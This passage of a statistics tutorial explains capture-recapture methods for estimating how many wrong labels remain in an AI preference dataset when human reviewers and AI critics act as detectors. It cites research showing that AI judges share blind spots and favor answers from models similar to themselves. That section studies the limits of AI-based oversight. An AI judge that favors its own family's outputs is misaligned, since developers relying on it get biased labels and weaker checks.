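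Both detectors must review the same fixed dataset. If someone corrects some of A's findings before B starts, the estimate will be too high. Suppose a developer corrects 40 of the 120 errors that A found. B would then find half of the remaining 80, along with 140 errors that A missed. B's total would fall to 180 and the overlap to 40, so the estimate would rise from 400 to 540. Adding new pairs between the reviews is less of a problem, because the estimate then roughly describes the larger dataset.

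Every flag the developer counts must be a real error. False alarms usually appear on only one list, so they increase a detector's total without increasing the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

The developer must also recognize when both detectors have found the same error. Missed matches make the estimate too high, while false matches make it too low. If the developer overlooked 6 of the 60 matches, the counted overlap would be 54 and the estimate would rise to 444. Giving each preference pair a permanent ID prevents most of these mistakes, but renumbering the dataset between reviews could cause them again.

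Theodoro's simulations show that the method of matching records can matter a lot. In one environment, 95% of the intervals contained the true number when Theodoro matched records by an exact ID, but only 40% did when records were matched by each action's effect, because different actions sometimes had the same effect.

The detectors must be independent, which means that whether A finds an error doesn't affect how likely B is to find it. The estimate is too low if they tend to find the same errors and too high if they tend to find different ones. Letting the AI critic read the human reviewer's notes would violate independence, but detectors that never communicate can also tend to miss the same errors. *What Prediction Markets Can See* treats its estimate as a diagnostic check, not a reliable total, partly because its two searches were likely to find the same markets.

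Finally, all errors must be equally easy for a given detector to find, although the detectors can differ in skill, as A and B do. If the same errors are easy for both detectors, those errors will make up too much of the overlap, and the estimate will be too low. According to Schwarz, this bias disappears if one of the detectors is equally likely to find every error. It also disappears if the errors that are hard for one detector are not especially hard for the other, which is a reason to use two different methods of review. But the estimate leaves out any error that neither detector could ever find, such as a false claim about Japanese etiquette that sounds right to both.

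## What do three or more detectors add?

With two detectors, the Lincoln-Petersen formula uses all three counts, leaving none to test it with. A third detector supplies more counts and may also find errors that the first two missed. Suppose that detector C separately reviews the same 10,000 pairs in the invented dataset and finds 170 confirmed errors. A or B had already found 100 of these, so the other 70 raise the number of known errors from 260 to 330.

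The 70 errors that only C found provide a check on the earlier estimate that A and B both missed 140. C found 100 of the 260 errors on their lists, or 38%. If C also found 38% of the errors that A and B both missed, there were about 182 of those. The estimated total is then 260 + 182 = 442, compared with 400 before. This calculation treats A and B as a single list, so it works even if they tend to find the same errors, but C must be independent of both.

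### Detection histories

A developer can use all the information from three detectors by recording a detection history for each error, with a 1 for each detector that found it and a 0 for each that missed it. The history 101 means that A and C found the error but B missed it. Wildlife researchers call this a capture history. Fewster (2015) explains that a population probably also contains animals whose history is all zeros, and these can't appear in the data.

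| History (A, B, C) | Found by | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | All three | 30 |
| 110 | A and B only | 30 |
| 101 | A and C only | 20 |
| 011 | B and C only | 50 |
| 100 | A only | 40 |
| 010 | B only | 90 |
| 001 | C only | 70 |
| 000 | None | ? |

With k detectors, an error has 2ᵏ possible histories. All but one can be observed, and the missing cell is the history in which no detector catches the error. Three detectors therefore give seven observed counts, four give 15 and ten give 1,023.

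The developer can now apply the Lincoln-Petersen formula to each pair of detectors:

- A and B: 120 × 200 / 60 = 400
- A and C: 120 × 170 / 50 = 408
- B and C: 200 × 170 / 80 = 425

These estimates are close together, which is only mildly reassuring, because all three will be too low if the same errors are easy for all three detectors to catch.

Another option is to assume that all three detectors are independent and fit a single total to all seven counts. Each detector's rate is then its own count divided by the total, N, and the number of missed errors is N multiplied by the three miss rates:

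N − 330 = N × (1 − 120/N) × (1 − 200/N) × (1 − 170/N)

No simple formula gives N, but a computer can find it by trial and error. At N = 431, both sides are about 101. The independence model therefore estimates 431 errors in total, 101 of them missed. The approximate 95% interval for the total is 396 to 466, considerably narrower than the one from A and B alone.

### Log-linear models

The statistician Stephen Fienberg showed in 1972 how to drop the assumption that every pair of detectors is independent. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. With three detectors, where a, b and c are the digits of the detection history, the full model is:

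log(expected count) = u + u_A·a + u_B·b + u_C·c + u_AB·ab + u_AC·ac + u_BC·bc + u_ABC·abc

For the history 000, every term except u disappears, so u is the logarithm of the expected count in the missing cell. The developer wants to estimate u, and the other terms describe how the seven observed counts relate to it.

The main effects u_A, u_B and u_C reflect how good each detector is. For example, u_A sets the ratio of errors that only A found to errors that no detector found.

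The pairwise interactions, u_AB, u_AC and u_BC, allow for two detectors finding the same errors more or less often than they would by chance. An odds ratio measures this dependence. For A and B, it is the odds that A finds an error that B found, divided by the odds that A finds an error that B missed. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means they tend to find the same errors. The term u_AB is the logarithm of this ratio among the errors that C missed.

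The highest interaction, u_ABC, allows the odds ratio for A and B to differ between the errors that C found and those it missed. The model now has eight terms but only seven observed counts, so one term must be fixed. By convention, researchers set u_ABC to zero, though they cannot test this assumption with the counts.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains what this convention assumes. With two detectors, the assumption is that they are independent. With three, the odds ratio for any two detectors must be the same whether or not the third found the error. With four, certain ratios of odds ratios must be equal, and it is hard to say whether that is plausible for any real set of reviewers. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) points out that the assumption holds automatically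 if two of the detectors are independent given the rest.

In 1989 Richard Cormack treated these models as a form of Poisson regression, a standard method for analyzing counts, so ordinary statistical software can fit them.

### The three-detector formula

If every pairwise interaction stays in the model, the missing cell has a simple formula. Writing n₁₁₁ for the number of errors with history 111, and so on, the odds ratio for A and B among the errors that C found is:

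(n₁₁₁ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁) = (30 × 70) / (20 × 50) = 2.1

Among the errors that C missed, it is:

(n₁₁₀ × n₀₀₀) / (n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀) = (30 × n₀₀₀) / (40 × 90) = n₀₀₀ / 120

Setting the two equal and solving for the missing cell gives Fienberg's formula:

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁) = (30 × 40 × 90 × 70) / (30 × 20 × 50) = 252

The estimated total is 330 + 252 = 582. Starting with A and C, or with B and C, gives the same 252. Statisticians call this model saturated because it has as many terms as there are counts, so it reproduces the counts exactly.

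As the second equation shows, the estimate is large because the saturated model assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among the errors C missed as among those C found, where it is 2.1. If A and B were independent among the errors C missed, the odds ratio there would be 1 and the missing cell would be 120, less than half the estimate.

A developer can instead assume that the other two detectors are independent among the errors that C missed. The estimate is then 120, whatever happened among the errors that C found. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) show in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* that two lists only need to be independent among the cases that all the other lists missed. Their method also lets this assumption hold separately within groups of cases that share known characteristics, which for preference data could be the topic of the prompt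 or the length of the responses.

The saturated model's estimate is also much less precise. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 366 to 798 total errors, or 36 to 468 missed ones. This interval is more than six times as wide as the independence model's and contains all of it.

Chance also pushes the saturated estimate upward on average, as it does with two detectors. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025), in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation*, extend Chapman's correction to any number of lists. For this model, they add one to each count in the denominator:

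7,560,000 / (31 × 21 × 51) ≈ 228

With two detectors, Chapman's correction lowered the estimate by only 2 errors. Here it lowers it by 24.

### Do the data favor 101 or 252?

A goodness-of-fit test compares the observed counts with those a model predicts. The independence model predicts that all three detectors would find 22 errors in common, but they found 30. Its other predictions are closer. The total misfit, called the deviance, is 5.54. If the detectors were independent, chance would produce a misfit at least this large about 14% of the time, so the test does not reject independence.

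It does not confirm independence either. Among the errors that the remaining detector found, the odds ratios are 2.1 for A and B, 1.8 for A and C, and 2.0 for B and C, which all suggest that the detectors tend to find the same errors. The 2.1 would be significant at the usual 5% level if tested alone, but a developer who tests several ratios can expect an occasional false alarm.

Between independence and the saturated model are six others, which allow one or two pairs of detectors to be dependent:

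| Dependent pairs | Missed | Total | Deviance | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 431 | 5.54 | 13.5 | 28.7 |
| AB | 112 | 442 | 4.41 | 14.4 | 33.4 |
| AC | 106 | 436 | 5.13 | 15.1 | 34.1 |
| BC | 105 | 435 | 5.46 | 15.5 | 34.5 |
| AB, AC | 126 | 456 | 3.45 | 15.4 | 38.2 |
| AB, BC | 140 | 470 | 3.54 | 15.5 | 38.3 |
| AC, BC | 120 | 450 | 4.77 | 16.8 | 39.6 |
| All three | 252 | 582 | 0 | 14.0 | 40.6 |

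Adding terms always reduces the misfit, so researchers usually compare models by a score that penalizes extra terms, with lower scores being better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 to the deviance for each term. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead adds the natural logarithm of the sample size for each term, about 5.8 for 330 errors.

The independence model has the lowest score on both criteria. Its AIC is less than half a point below the saturated model's, which is practically a tie. Its BIC is almost 12 points lower, but that gap depends on what counts as the sample size. Silverman, Chan and Vincent (2023), in *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection*, note that the sample size could also be the number of observed counts, and that no strong argument of principle settles the choice. With a sample size of 7 instead of 330, the gap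 shrinks to 0.3.

Even a decisive score would be weak evidence about the missing cell. In *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023) fitted the eight models to simulated data on 200,000 cases, in which 20% of the cases on one list were passed on to another. The estimated totals ranged from about 153,000 to 877,000. The model with the best AIC estimated about 307,000, while the independence model, which had the worst AIC, estimated 199,910 and was almost exactly right only by luck. Something similar could happen in label review if a human reviewer forwarded some doubtful pairs to a second reviewer.

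### Averaging, and admitting that a choice was made

A developer can average the models' estimates, giving better-scoring models more weight, instead of picking one model. For the invented data, the average is about 139 missed errors with standard weights based on AIC and about 103 with weights based on BIC. The result still depends on the criterion and on which models are included.

If the developer picks one model, the usual interval is too narrow because it assumes that model was known in advance. Silverman and colleagues correct this with the bootstrap. They draw many new datasets at random from the original records, choose a model for each one and measure how much the estimates vary. In three datasets with four or five lists, the original best model was chosen again in only 15% to 38% of the new datasets.

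One of these datasets contains 4,400 recorded deaths from the Kosovo war, collected from four lists. The chosen model estimated about 10,400 deaths. Its 95% interval was 9,100 to 12,000 when Silverman and colleagues treated the choice of model as fixed, and 6,900 to 18,000 when they accounted for uncertainty in that choice.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues analyzed the same deaths and got about 16,900 from the saturated model. They got about 9,700 by assuming only that two of the lists were independent. They could defend this assumption because the two organizations had interviewed refugees separately, in similar places, and had made no effort to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses. A developer can likewise justify a model by how the detectors work, which is a better reason to choose it than a small difference in AIC.

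Statisticians agree less about how many terms to keep once the highest interaction is gone. Fienberg advised using as few as the data allow, because each extra term makes the estimate less precise. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the saturated model, because wrongly leaving out a term can bias the estimate by any amount. For the invented data, reporting 101 without 252 would be misleading.

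### When the cells run empty

More detectors find more errors but also spread them over more histories. Baillargeon and Rivest (2007) describe *Rcapture*, a software package for these models, and reanalyze a study that caught 68 snowshoe hares on six occasions. Six occasions allow 63 observable histories, nearly one per hare. Population estimates from ten models ranged from 74 to 91, and the upper end of the interval depended noticeably on how the analysis treated two hares that were caught on all six occasions.

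An empty cell can also leave a model with no estimate. If there were no errors that A and B both found and C missed, the three-detector formula would divide by zero. Silverman and colleagues met this problem in records of 123 Korean women forced into sexual exploitation in occupied Indonesia during the Second World War. One combination of the three lists was empty, and two of the eight models, including the saturated one, had no valid estimate. Software may still print a number, so Silverman and colleagues recommend a formal check whenever a cell is empty.

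Small cells reduce precision even when none are empty. In one of Zult and colleagues' simulations, four independent lists each covered between 20% and 35% of a population of 1,000. The correct, simple model had a standard error of 30. The saturated model was also correct but had ten unnecessary terms, and its standard error was 287 even with their bias correction.

One remedy is to merge detectors. For a study of human trafficking in New Orleans, with 186 cases on eight lists, Silverman and colleagues combined the four smallest lists into one. A developer with dozens of reviewers could likewise divide them into three teams and assign each pair to one member of each team, so that each team counts as one detector.

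### Many reviewers who each see part of the data

Often nobody has planned such teams. Suppose instead that 50 reviewers each check 600 randomly chosen pairs from the invented dataset. On average, three people see each pair, but about 450 pairs go unseen. Detection histories are of little use here, because there are over a thousand trillion possible ones and a 0 could mean that a reviewer either missed the error or never saw the pair.

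A simpler method ignores who found each error and counts only how many people found it. Say the reviewers make 446 confirmed finds, covering 260 different errors:

| Number of reviewers who found the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 150 | 60 | 30 | 14 | 6 |

The method is based on an idea that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The larger the share of errors that have been found only once, the more errors probably remain unfound. The chance that the next find will be a new error is roughly the number of errors found once divided by the number of finds, which here is 150 / 446, or 34%.

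The other 66%, called the sample coverage, is the estimated chance that the next find will be an error already on the list. If all errors are equally easy to find, the 260 known errors make up about 66% of the total, so the total is about 260 / 0.664 = 392, and about 132 errors were missed.

But the errors in the table do not look equally easy to find. If they were, about 11 of them should have been found by four or more reviewers, and 20 were. Pollock (2002) credits Anne Chao and colleagues with a series of papers that use sample coverage when some members of a population are easier to catch than others. In 1992 Chao and Shen-Ming Lee proposed this estimator:

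N = D / C + (f₁ / C) × γ²

D is the number of different errors found, C is the sample coverage and f₁ is the number of errors found once. The last term, γ², measures how unequal the errors are. With n for the total number of finds and fᵢ for the number of errors found i times, its estimate is:

γ² = (D / C) × Σ i(i − 1)fᵢ / [n(n − 1)] − 1

A negative result counts as zero. For the table, the sum is 2 × 60 + 6 × 30 + 12 × 14 + 20 × 6 = 588, so γ² is 392 × 588 / (446 × 445) − 1, or about 0.16. The correction adds 226 × 0.16, or about 36 errors, and raises the estimate to 428.

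The same counts can also predict how many new errors another round of review would find. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new butterfly species two more years of trapping in Malaya would produce. Fisher's answer, 75, comes from taking the number of species caught once, subtracting the number caught twice, adding the number caught three times, and so on. For the label errors, the same calculation gives 150 − 60 + 30 − 14 + 6 = 112 new errors from a second round of the same size. A developer can test this prediction by carrying out part of that round.

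Coverage methods are less suitable when a few detectors each review everything. A, B and C made 490 finds of 330 different errors, and 200 errors were found only once, so the coverage formula gives 330 / (1 − 200/490), or about 558 errors. This is far above the independence model's 431, even though both calculations assume that errors are equally easy to find. The fraction 200/490 is the share of finds that the other two detectors missed, so 1 − 200/490, or 0.592, measures the coverage of two detectors rather than three. Any two detectors found 263 different errors on average, and 263 / 0.592 is about 445, much closer to 431. This mismatch matters little with 50 reviewers, because leaving one out barely changes the coverage.

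The estimate also depends on how pairs are assigned. If some pairs go to only one reviewer, nobody else can find their errors, so more errors are found only once and the estimate rises. Assigning pairs at random and recording who saw each one at least prevents effects of the schedule from being mistaken for differences between easy and hard errors. False alarms that survive adjudication also raise the estimate by adding to the number of errors found once.

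## What happens when detectors miss the same errors?

The estimate of 140 missed errors in the invented dataset depends on detectors A and B being independent. If they are not, the estimate changes with the odds ratio between them, written here as w.

A's odds were 60 to 140 on the errors that B found, and 60 to an unknown number on the errors that B missed. Dividing the two gives:

w = (60 / 140) / (60 / missed) = missed / 140

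The number of missed errors is therefore w × 140.

| w | Missed by both | Total errors | Share of B's misses that A found | Share of all errors that A or B found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 330 | 46% | 79% |
| 1 | 140 | 400 | 30% | 65% |
| 2 | 280 | 540 | 18% | 48% |
| 5 | 700 | 960 | 8% | 27% |

All four rows fit the same data. The 95% interval calculated earlier, 79 to 196 missed errors, allows for chance but assumes that w is exactly 1.

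### Blind spots and specialists

Suppose that A and B can recognize 400 of the wrong labels and find these independently. Another 300 wrong labels involve claims like the one about Japanese etiquette, which sound right to both, so neither detector finds them. A still finds 120 errors, B finds 200 and they share 60, so the estimate stays at 400 when the true total is 700. The missing cell contains 440 errors, and w is 3.1. Errors that are hard but not impossible for both detectors to find also make the estimate too low, but by less.

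In other fields too, this bias usually makes the estimated total too low. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give the example of cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital discharge records. Both sources are more likely to include severe cases, so they overlap more than independent sources would, which lowers the estimate.

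Specialized detectors can make the estimate too high. Suppose the dataset has 200 factual errors and 200 arithmetic errors. A finds half of the factual errors and a tenth of the arithmetic ones, while B finds a tenth of the factual errors and nine tenths of the arithmetic ones. Their totals are still 120 and 200, but they share only about 28 errors. The formula gives 857 errors, more than twice the true number, and w is about 0.2. If the developer applies the formula separately to each type of error, it gives the correct answer of 200 for each.

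### Models with similar training

Adding a second language model is a cheap way to get another detector. But models from different companies train on much of the same text, and some also train on another model's answers or judgments, so several detectors can learn the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

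A developer can't convert these percentages into w. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas w depends on how often both fail on the same item. Two detectors that both accept a wrong preference label always agree, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) built on a measure that counts shared failures. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Using their version of the measure, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

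They also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from a more capable Llama model. Preference pairs often contain responses from different models, and detectors that favor the same model may pass the same wrong labels.

The best evidence on preference pairs comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked AI judges to choose the better response in pairs that had a trusted label, then calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation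 of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Accuracy and correlation together determine the odds ratio, which is about 2.4 for two of the small models and about 40 for two of the leading ones. To illustrate a ratio of 40, suppose two leading models check 1,000 mislabeled pairs by choosing the better response, and each catches 92% of the errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 6 errors. With a correlation of 0.56, they both miss about 48. But they both catch 888, and each catches only 32 that the other misses, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates that they both missed about one.

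Mislabeled pairs have already fooled one person, so they are probably harder than this study's benchmark pairs, and the true figures could be quite different. The study also doesn't show why the leading models share errors. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each pair barely changed the correlation, and brief extra training on preferences did not raise the correlation among small models.

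Choosing models from different companies did not help much either. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. It was 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. A strong and a weak model may therefore be more independent than two strong ones, although the weak model will find fewer errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only a small part of the overlap. However, the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may reflect a reading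 of the task that the models share but most people do not. In over half of the wrong answers on those 51 items, the model chose "contradiction" where most people did not.

### Ten runs of one model

A developer could also run the same model several times and treat each run as a detector, since its answers vary a little. Zhang and Martinez (2026) show in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that this adds little. They had seven open models judge whether each of 250 answers matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompt conditions, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

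On the main part of the benchmark, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A standard formula converts a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judgments that n related ones are worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth no more than two. The same formula applies to panels of different models:

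| Judges | Average correlation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of one model (Zhang and Martinez) | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Treating two runs of a model as separate detectors can leave almost all the missed errors out of the estimate. Suppose the model finds half of 400 errors on each run, with a correlation of 0.8 between runs. Each run finds 200 errors, and 180 of them are the same, so together the runs find 220. The formula estimates 222 errors in total, which implies that both runs missed only 2, when they actually missed 180.

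Zhang and Martinez found a similar failure in a statistical model that estimates a judge's error rate from its repeated answers. When the model treated the runs as independent, it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. They then used a beta-binomial model, which accounts for agreement between repeated answers by giving each item its own chance of acceptance. On the main part of the benchmark, this model's 95% intervals contained the true rate of false acceptances about 90% of the time. For capture-recapture, it is simpler to merge all runs of one model into a single list and count them as one detector.

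### Shared instructions and shared notes

Detectors can also miss the same errors because they follow the same guidelines. If the guidelines tell reviewers to reward detail, a human and an AI critic may both approve a label that prefers a long answer containing a false claim. That label counts as an error only if the adjudicator applies a better rule, since an adjudicator who also rewards detail would mark it correct.

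*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that an ambiguous task leads people and language models to make the same errors. It gives people the same instructions as a model and uses their systematic errors to estimate how many of the model's errors come from the ambiguity. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, raise the possibility that language models make overlapping errors because they share a codebook, the written rules for labeling.

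When AI judges make the same errors, it is hard to tell whether their instructions or their training is the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and finds that the two make many of the same errors. Possible reasons include literal readings of the rubric, unwritten conventions, similar training and a tendency to avoid top scores. The data could not show which of these mattered.

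A more avoidable problem arises when the human reviewer (A) reads the AI's (B's) critique first. Suppose B's critiques persuade A to accept 70 of the 140 errors that only B would otherwise have found. A's list grows to 190 and the overlap to 130. The estimated total drops from 400 to 292, and the estimated number missed from 140 to 32, although the two detectors together have found no new errors. If A instead skips the pairs that B has already flagged, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes far too high.

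In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts by what they reveal about the speaker, annotators made their own judgments before seeing the model's output, which revealed some examples they had overlooked. A developer can do the same, using A's first list for the estimate and the later discussion to correct labels.

### Do people and models miss the same errors?

A human reviewer and an AI critic should make more independent errors than two AI critics, and the evidence mostly supports this. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, using the kind of images people submit as evidence in consumer disputes. Across 999 images, human errors had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34 with each model's errors, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

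Tan and colleagues describe human and model errors as "largely uncorrelated", but even a correlation of this size, which most researchers would call weak, can multiply the estimated number of missed errors several times over. In the invented dataset, a correlation of 0.21 between A's and B's finds would mean that w is 3 and that A and B missed the same 420 errors. At 0.26 they would both have missed about 630, and at 0.34 about 1,860. These figures are not predictions, because spotting a fake photograph is very different from judging two written answers.

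Other studies ask people and models to mark errors in a text, which is closer to what A and B do. They usually measure overlap with an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared finds divided by the combined length of both lists. On longer texts in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people scored 0.34 with each other, while one of the groups scored 0.16 with the model Gemma 3. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also finds that people mostly overlap more with each other than with language models, though the score between people never exceeds 0.51.

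However, low overlap does not prove independence. The F1 score for A and B is 2 × 60 / (120 + 200), or 0.375, whether w is 0.5 or 5. Overlap can also be low because a model misses most errors or raises many false alarms.

The same difficulty affects a small case study of code review. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) analyzes 18 pieces of work by one software team. Two to four language models had reviewed each piece separately, and the models came from five companies. A person reconciled their findings into a list of 154 confirmed issues, with help from a Claude model that was also one of the reviewers. Of these issues, 87 had been found by only one model, and the median overlap between two models was 37% of the issues that either had found. Stone takes this as a sign that models from different companies have different blind spots.

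The 37% overlap is good evidence for using more than one model to find errors, but much weaker evidence that the models are independent. If each model finds half of all issues, a 37% overlap means an odds ratio of about 1.4, where 1 would mean independence. If each finds only 35%, the same overlap means an odds ratio of about 3.6. We can't tell from Stone's data which is right, because the list leaves out issues that every model missed. As Stone points out, this makes each model's measured detection rate an upper limit.

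The counts also suggest that the models did not detect issues independently, probably because some issues were easy for every model. All four models found 14 issues, while exactly three found 10. No model's measured detection rate was above 64%, and if four models detected issues independently at that rate, we would expect more than twice as many issues found by exactly three models as by all four.

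### Why the counts cannot reveal the odds ratio

With two detectors, every value of w reproduces the three observed counts exactly. Reviewing more data would reduce the effect of chance but leave w just as uncertain. In 20,000 similar pairs, A and B would find about 120 of the same errors, A alone would find another 120, and B alone would find 280. The estimated number missed by both would be w × 280.

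Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of assumption. A developer can use the observed counts to test assumptions about how the known errors are distributed across detection histories, but not assumptions about how the known errors relate to the missed ones. Two models can therefore fit the data equally well and give error totals that differ by any amount.

This remains true with a third detector. The saturated model for A, B and C estimated 252 missed errors by assuming that the odds ratio between A and B is the same whether or not C found the error. If the ratio is half as large among the errors C missed, the estimate is 126, and if it is twice as large, the estimate is 504. All three versions fit the seven counts exactly.

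A third detector can still rule out some values of w. C found 70 errors that A and B had both missed, so w must be at least 0.5. The upper limit of about 70 is much less useful, because w would be that high only if all 9,740 pairs that A and B left unflagged had wrong labels.

Measuring how often detectors agree cannot replace knowing the correct labels. In one test, Hossain and colleagues altered the trusted labels of up to 20% of 2,000 pairs so that a group of judges failed together. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made them look more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable.

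*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) shows the same limit with real labels. GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models given the same prompt, disagreed with human annotators on 31 and 35 records, 20 of them shared. Many of these disagreements turned out to be annotator errors. If all of them were, the formula would give an estimate of 8 more errors that both models missed. With w at 5, the estimate would be 41. Somebody would have to read records on which both models agreed with the annotator to find out how many errors they missed, and the study notes that nobody had.

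### Withhold the total or report a range?

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that without a justified assumption about the missed cases, "no estimate of the population size should be produced". On this view, a developer should not report 400 errors just because independence is the usual starting point. The developer would first have to explain, based on how A and B work, why they should be independent.

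Sun and colleagues offer an alternative for cases where independence is doubtful but researchers know something about the dependence. They set a lower and an upper limit on the odds ratio, rather than choosing one value, and report every total consistent with those limits. They used this method to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels, with one list from a field survey, one from two treatment centers and one from a crisis shelter. The three lists contained 306 different people. The survey and shelter lists alone gave an estimate of 272, fewer than the 306 already counted, which strongly suggests that the same people tended to appear on both.

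Standard log-linear models for the three lists gave estimates from 370 to 880. Sun and colleagues instead assumed that every pair of lists was independent or positively dependent. When they allowed odds ratios of up to 10, the 95% interval was 436 to 1,310. Lowering the limit to 5 narrowed the interval to 434 to 784, and lowering it to 3 narrowed it to 429 to 561.

A limit that is too strict can make an estimate look precise. The narrowest interval here comes from a limit of 3, and it is the least trustworthy. Under that limit, the overlap between the survey and the treatment centers implies at least 553 people, while the overlap between the survey and the shelter implies at most 409, and both can't be true. Sun and colleagues use this limit in their simulations as an example of a wrong assumption.

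For A and B, the ranges would be as follows. The last column adds an approximate 95% allowance for chance at each end.

| Assumed range for w | Missed errors | Total errors | Missed errors, allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 140 | 400 | 90 to 215 |
| 1 to 2 | 140 to 280 | 400 to 540 | 90 to 420 |
| 1 to 3 | 140 to 420 | 400 to 680 | 90 to 630 |
| 1 to 5 | 140 to 700 | 400 to 960 | 90 to 1,050 |
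| 0.5 to 5 | 70 to 700 | 330 to 960 | 45 to 1,050 |

Adding C narrows the range, because the total has to satisfy the limits for all three pairs of detectors. If every odds ratio is between 1 and 2, the total is between 425 and 540 before allowing for chance. A, B and C found 330 of those errors, so they missed between 95 and 210.

The limits are also an assumption that the data can't confirm, but readers can see them, dispute them and substitute their own, which is harder with a single total. The two positions are also closer than they first appear, because Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues objected to estimates without a justified assumption, and a range needs one too. They varied the odds ratio in their own study of deaths in the Kosovo war, and their estimate rose from about 9,700 with independent lists to 11,600 with an odds ratio of 1.25 and 12,900 with 1.43.

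The evidence does not support a confident upper limit for a human reviewer and an AI critic. The photograph study would suggest values above 4, but nobody has shown that its results apply to preference pairs. A limit of 2 would therefore need a specific justification, such as a test on errors the developer already knows about. Reviewing a random sample of pairs also avoids the problem, because chance alone decides which errors the resulting list can include.

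Even a wide range of estimates may be enough to make a decision. Suppose the developer will relabel the dataset if more than 3% of the labels are wrong. The total exceeds 300 errors for any w above about 0.3, so relabeling is justified unless A and B are strongly specialized. If the threshold is 5%, the decision changes at a w of about 1.7, so the developer needs better evidence about how A and B are related before deciding.

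## What happens when some errors are harder to find than others?

Two detectors can have different training and instructions and never see each other's notes, yet still find many of the same errors because those errors are easy to find. The Lincoln-Petersen formula then underestimates the total number of errors. Suppose another dataset contains 200 easy errors and 200 hard ones. Each detector has an 80% chance of finding any easy error and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Whether one detector finds a given error doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it.

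| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True number** | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| **Found by each detector** | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| **Found by both** | 128 | 2 | 130 |
| **Missed by both** | 8 | 162 | 170 |

A developer who doesn't know about the two groups would calculate 180 × 180 / 130, or about 249 errors. The detectors found 230 different errors, so this estimate implies that they missed about 19, when they actually missed 170. The usual 95% interval runs from 237 to 261, well below the true total of 400.

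The estimate is too low because the formula estimates one detector's success rate from the errors the other found, and 160 of those 180 are easy. The detector finds 130 of the 180 (72%) but only 45% of all errors. The counts are the same as they would be if the detectors were strongly dependent, with an odds ratio of 8.8.

The same thing happens with animals. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) describes an experiment in which researchers put 135 wild rabbits in an enclosure and set traps for 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits. Two standard methods that treat all rabbits as equally easy to catch gave estimates of 96 and 97.

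### How large is the bias?

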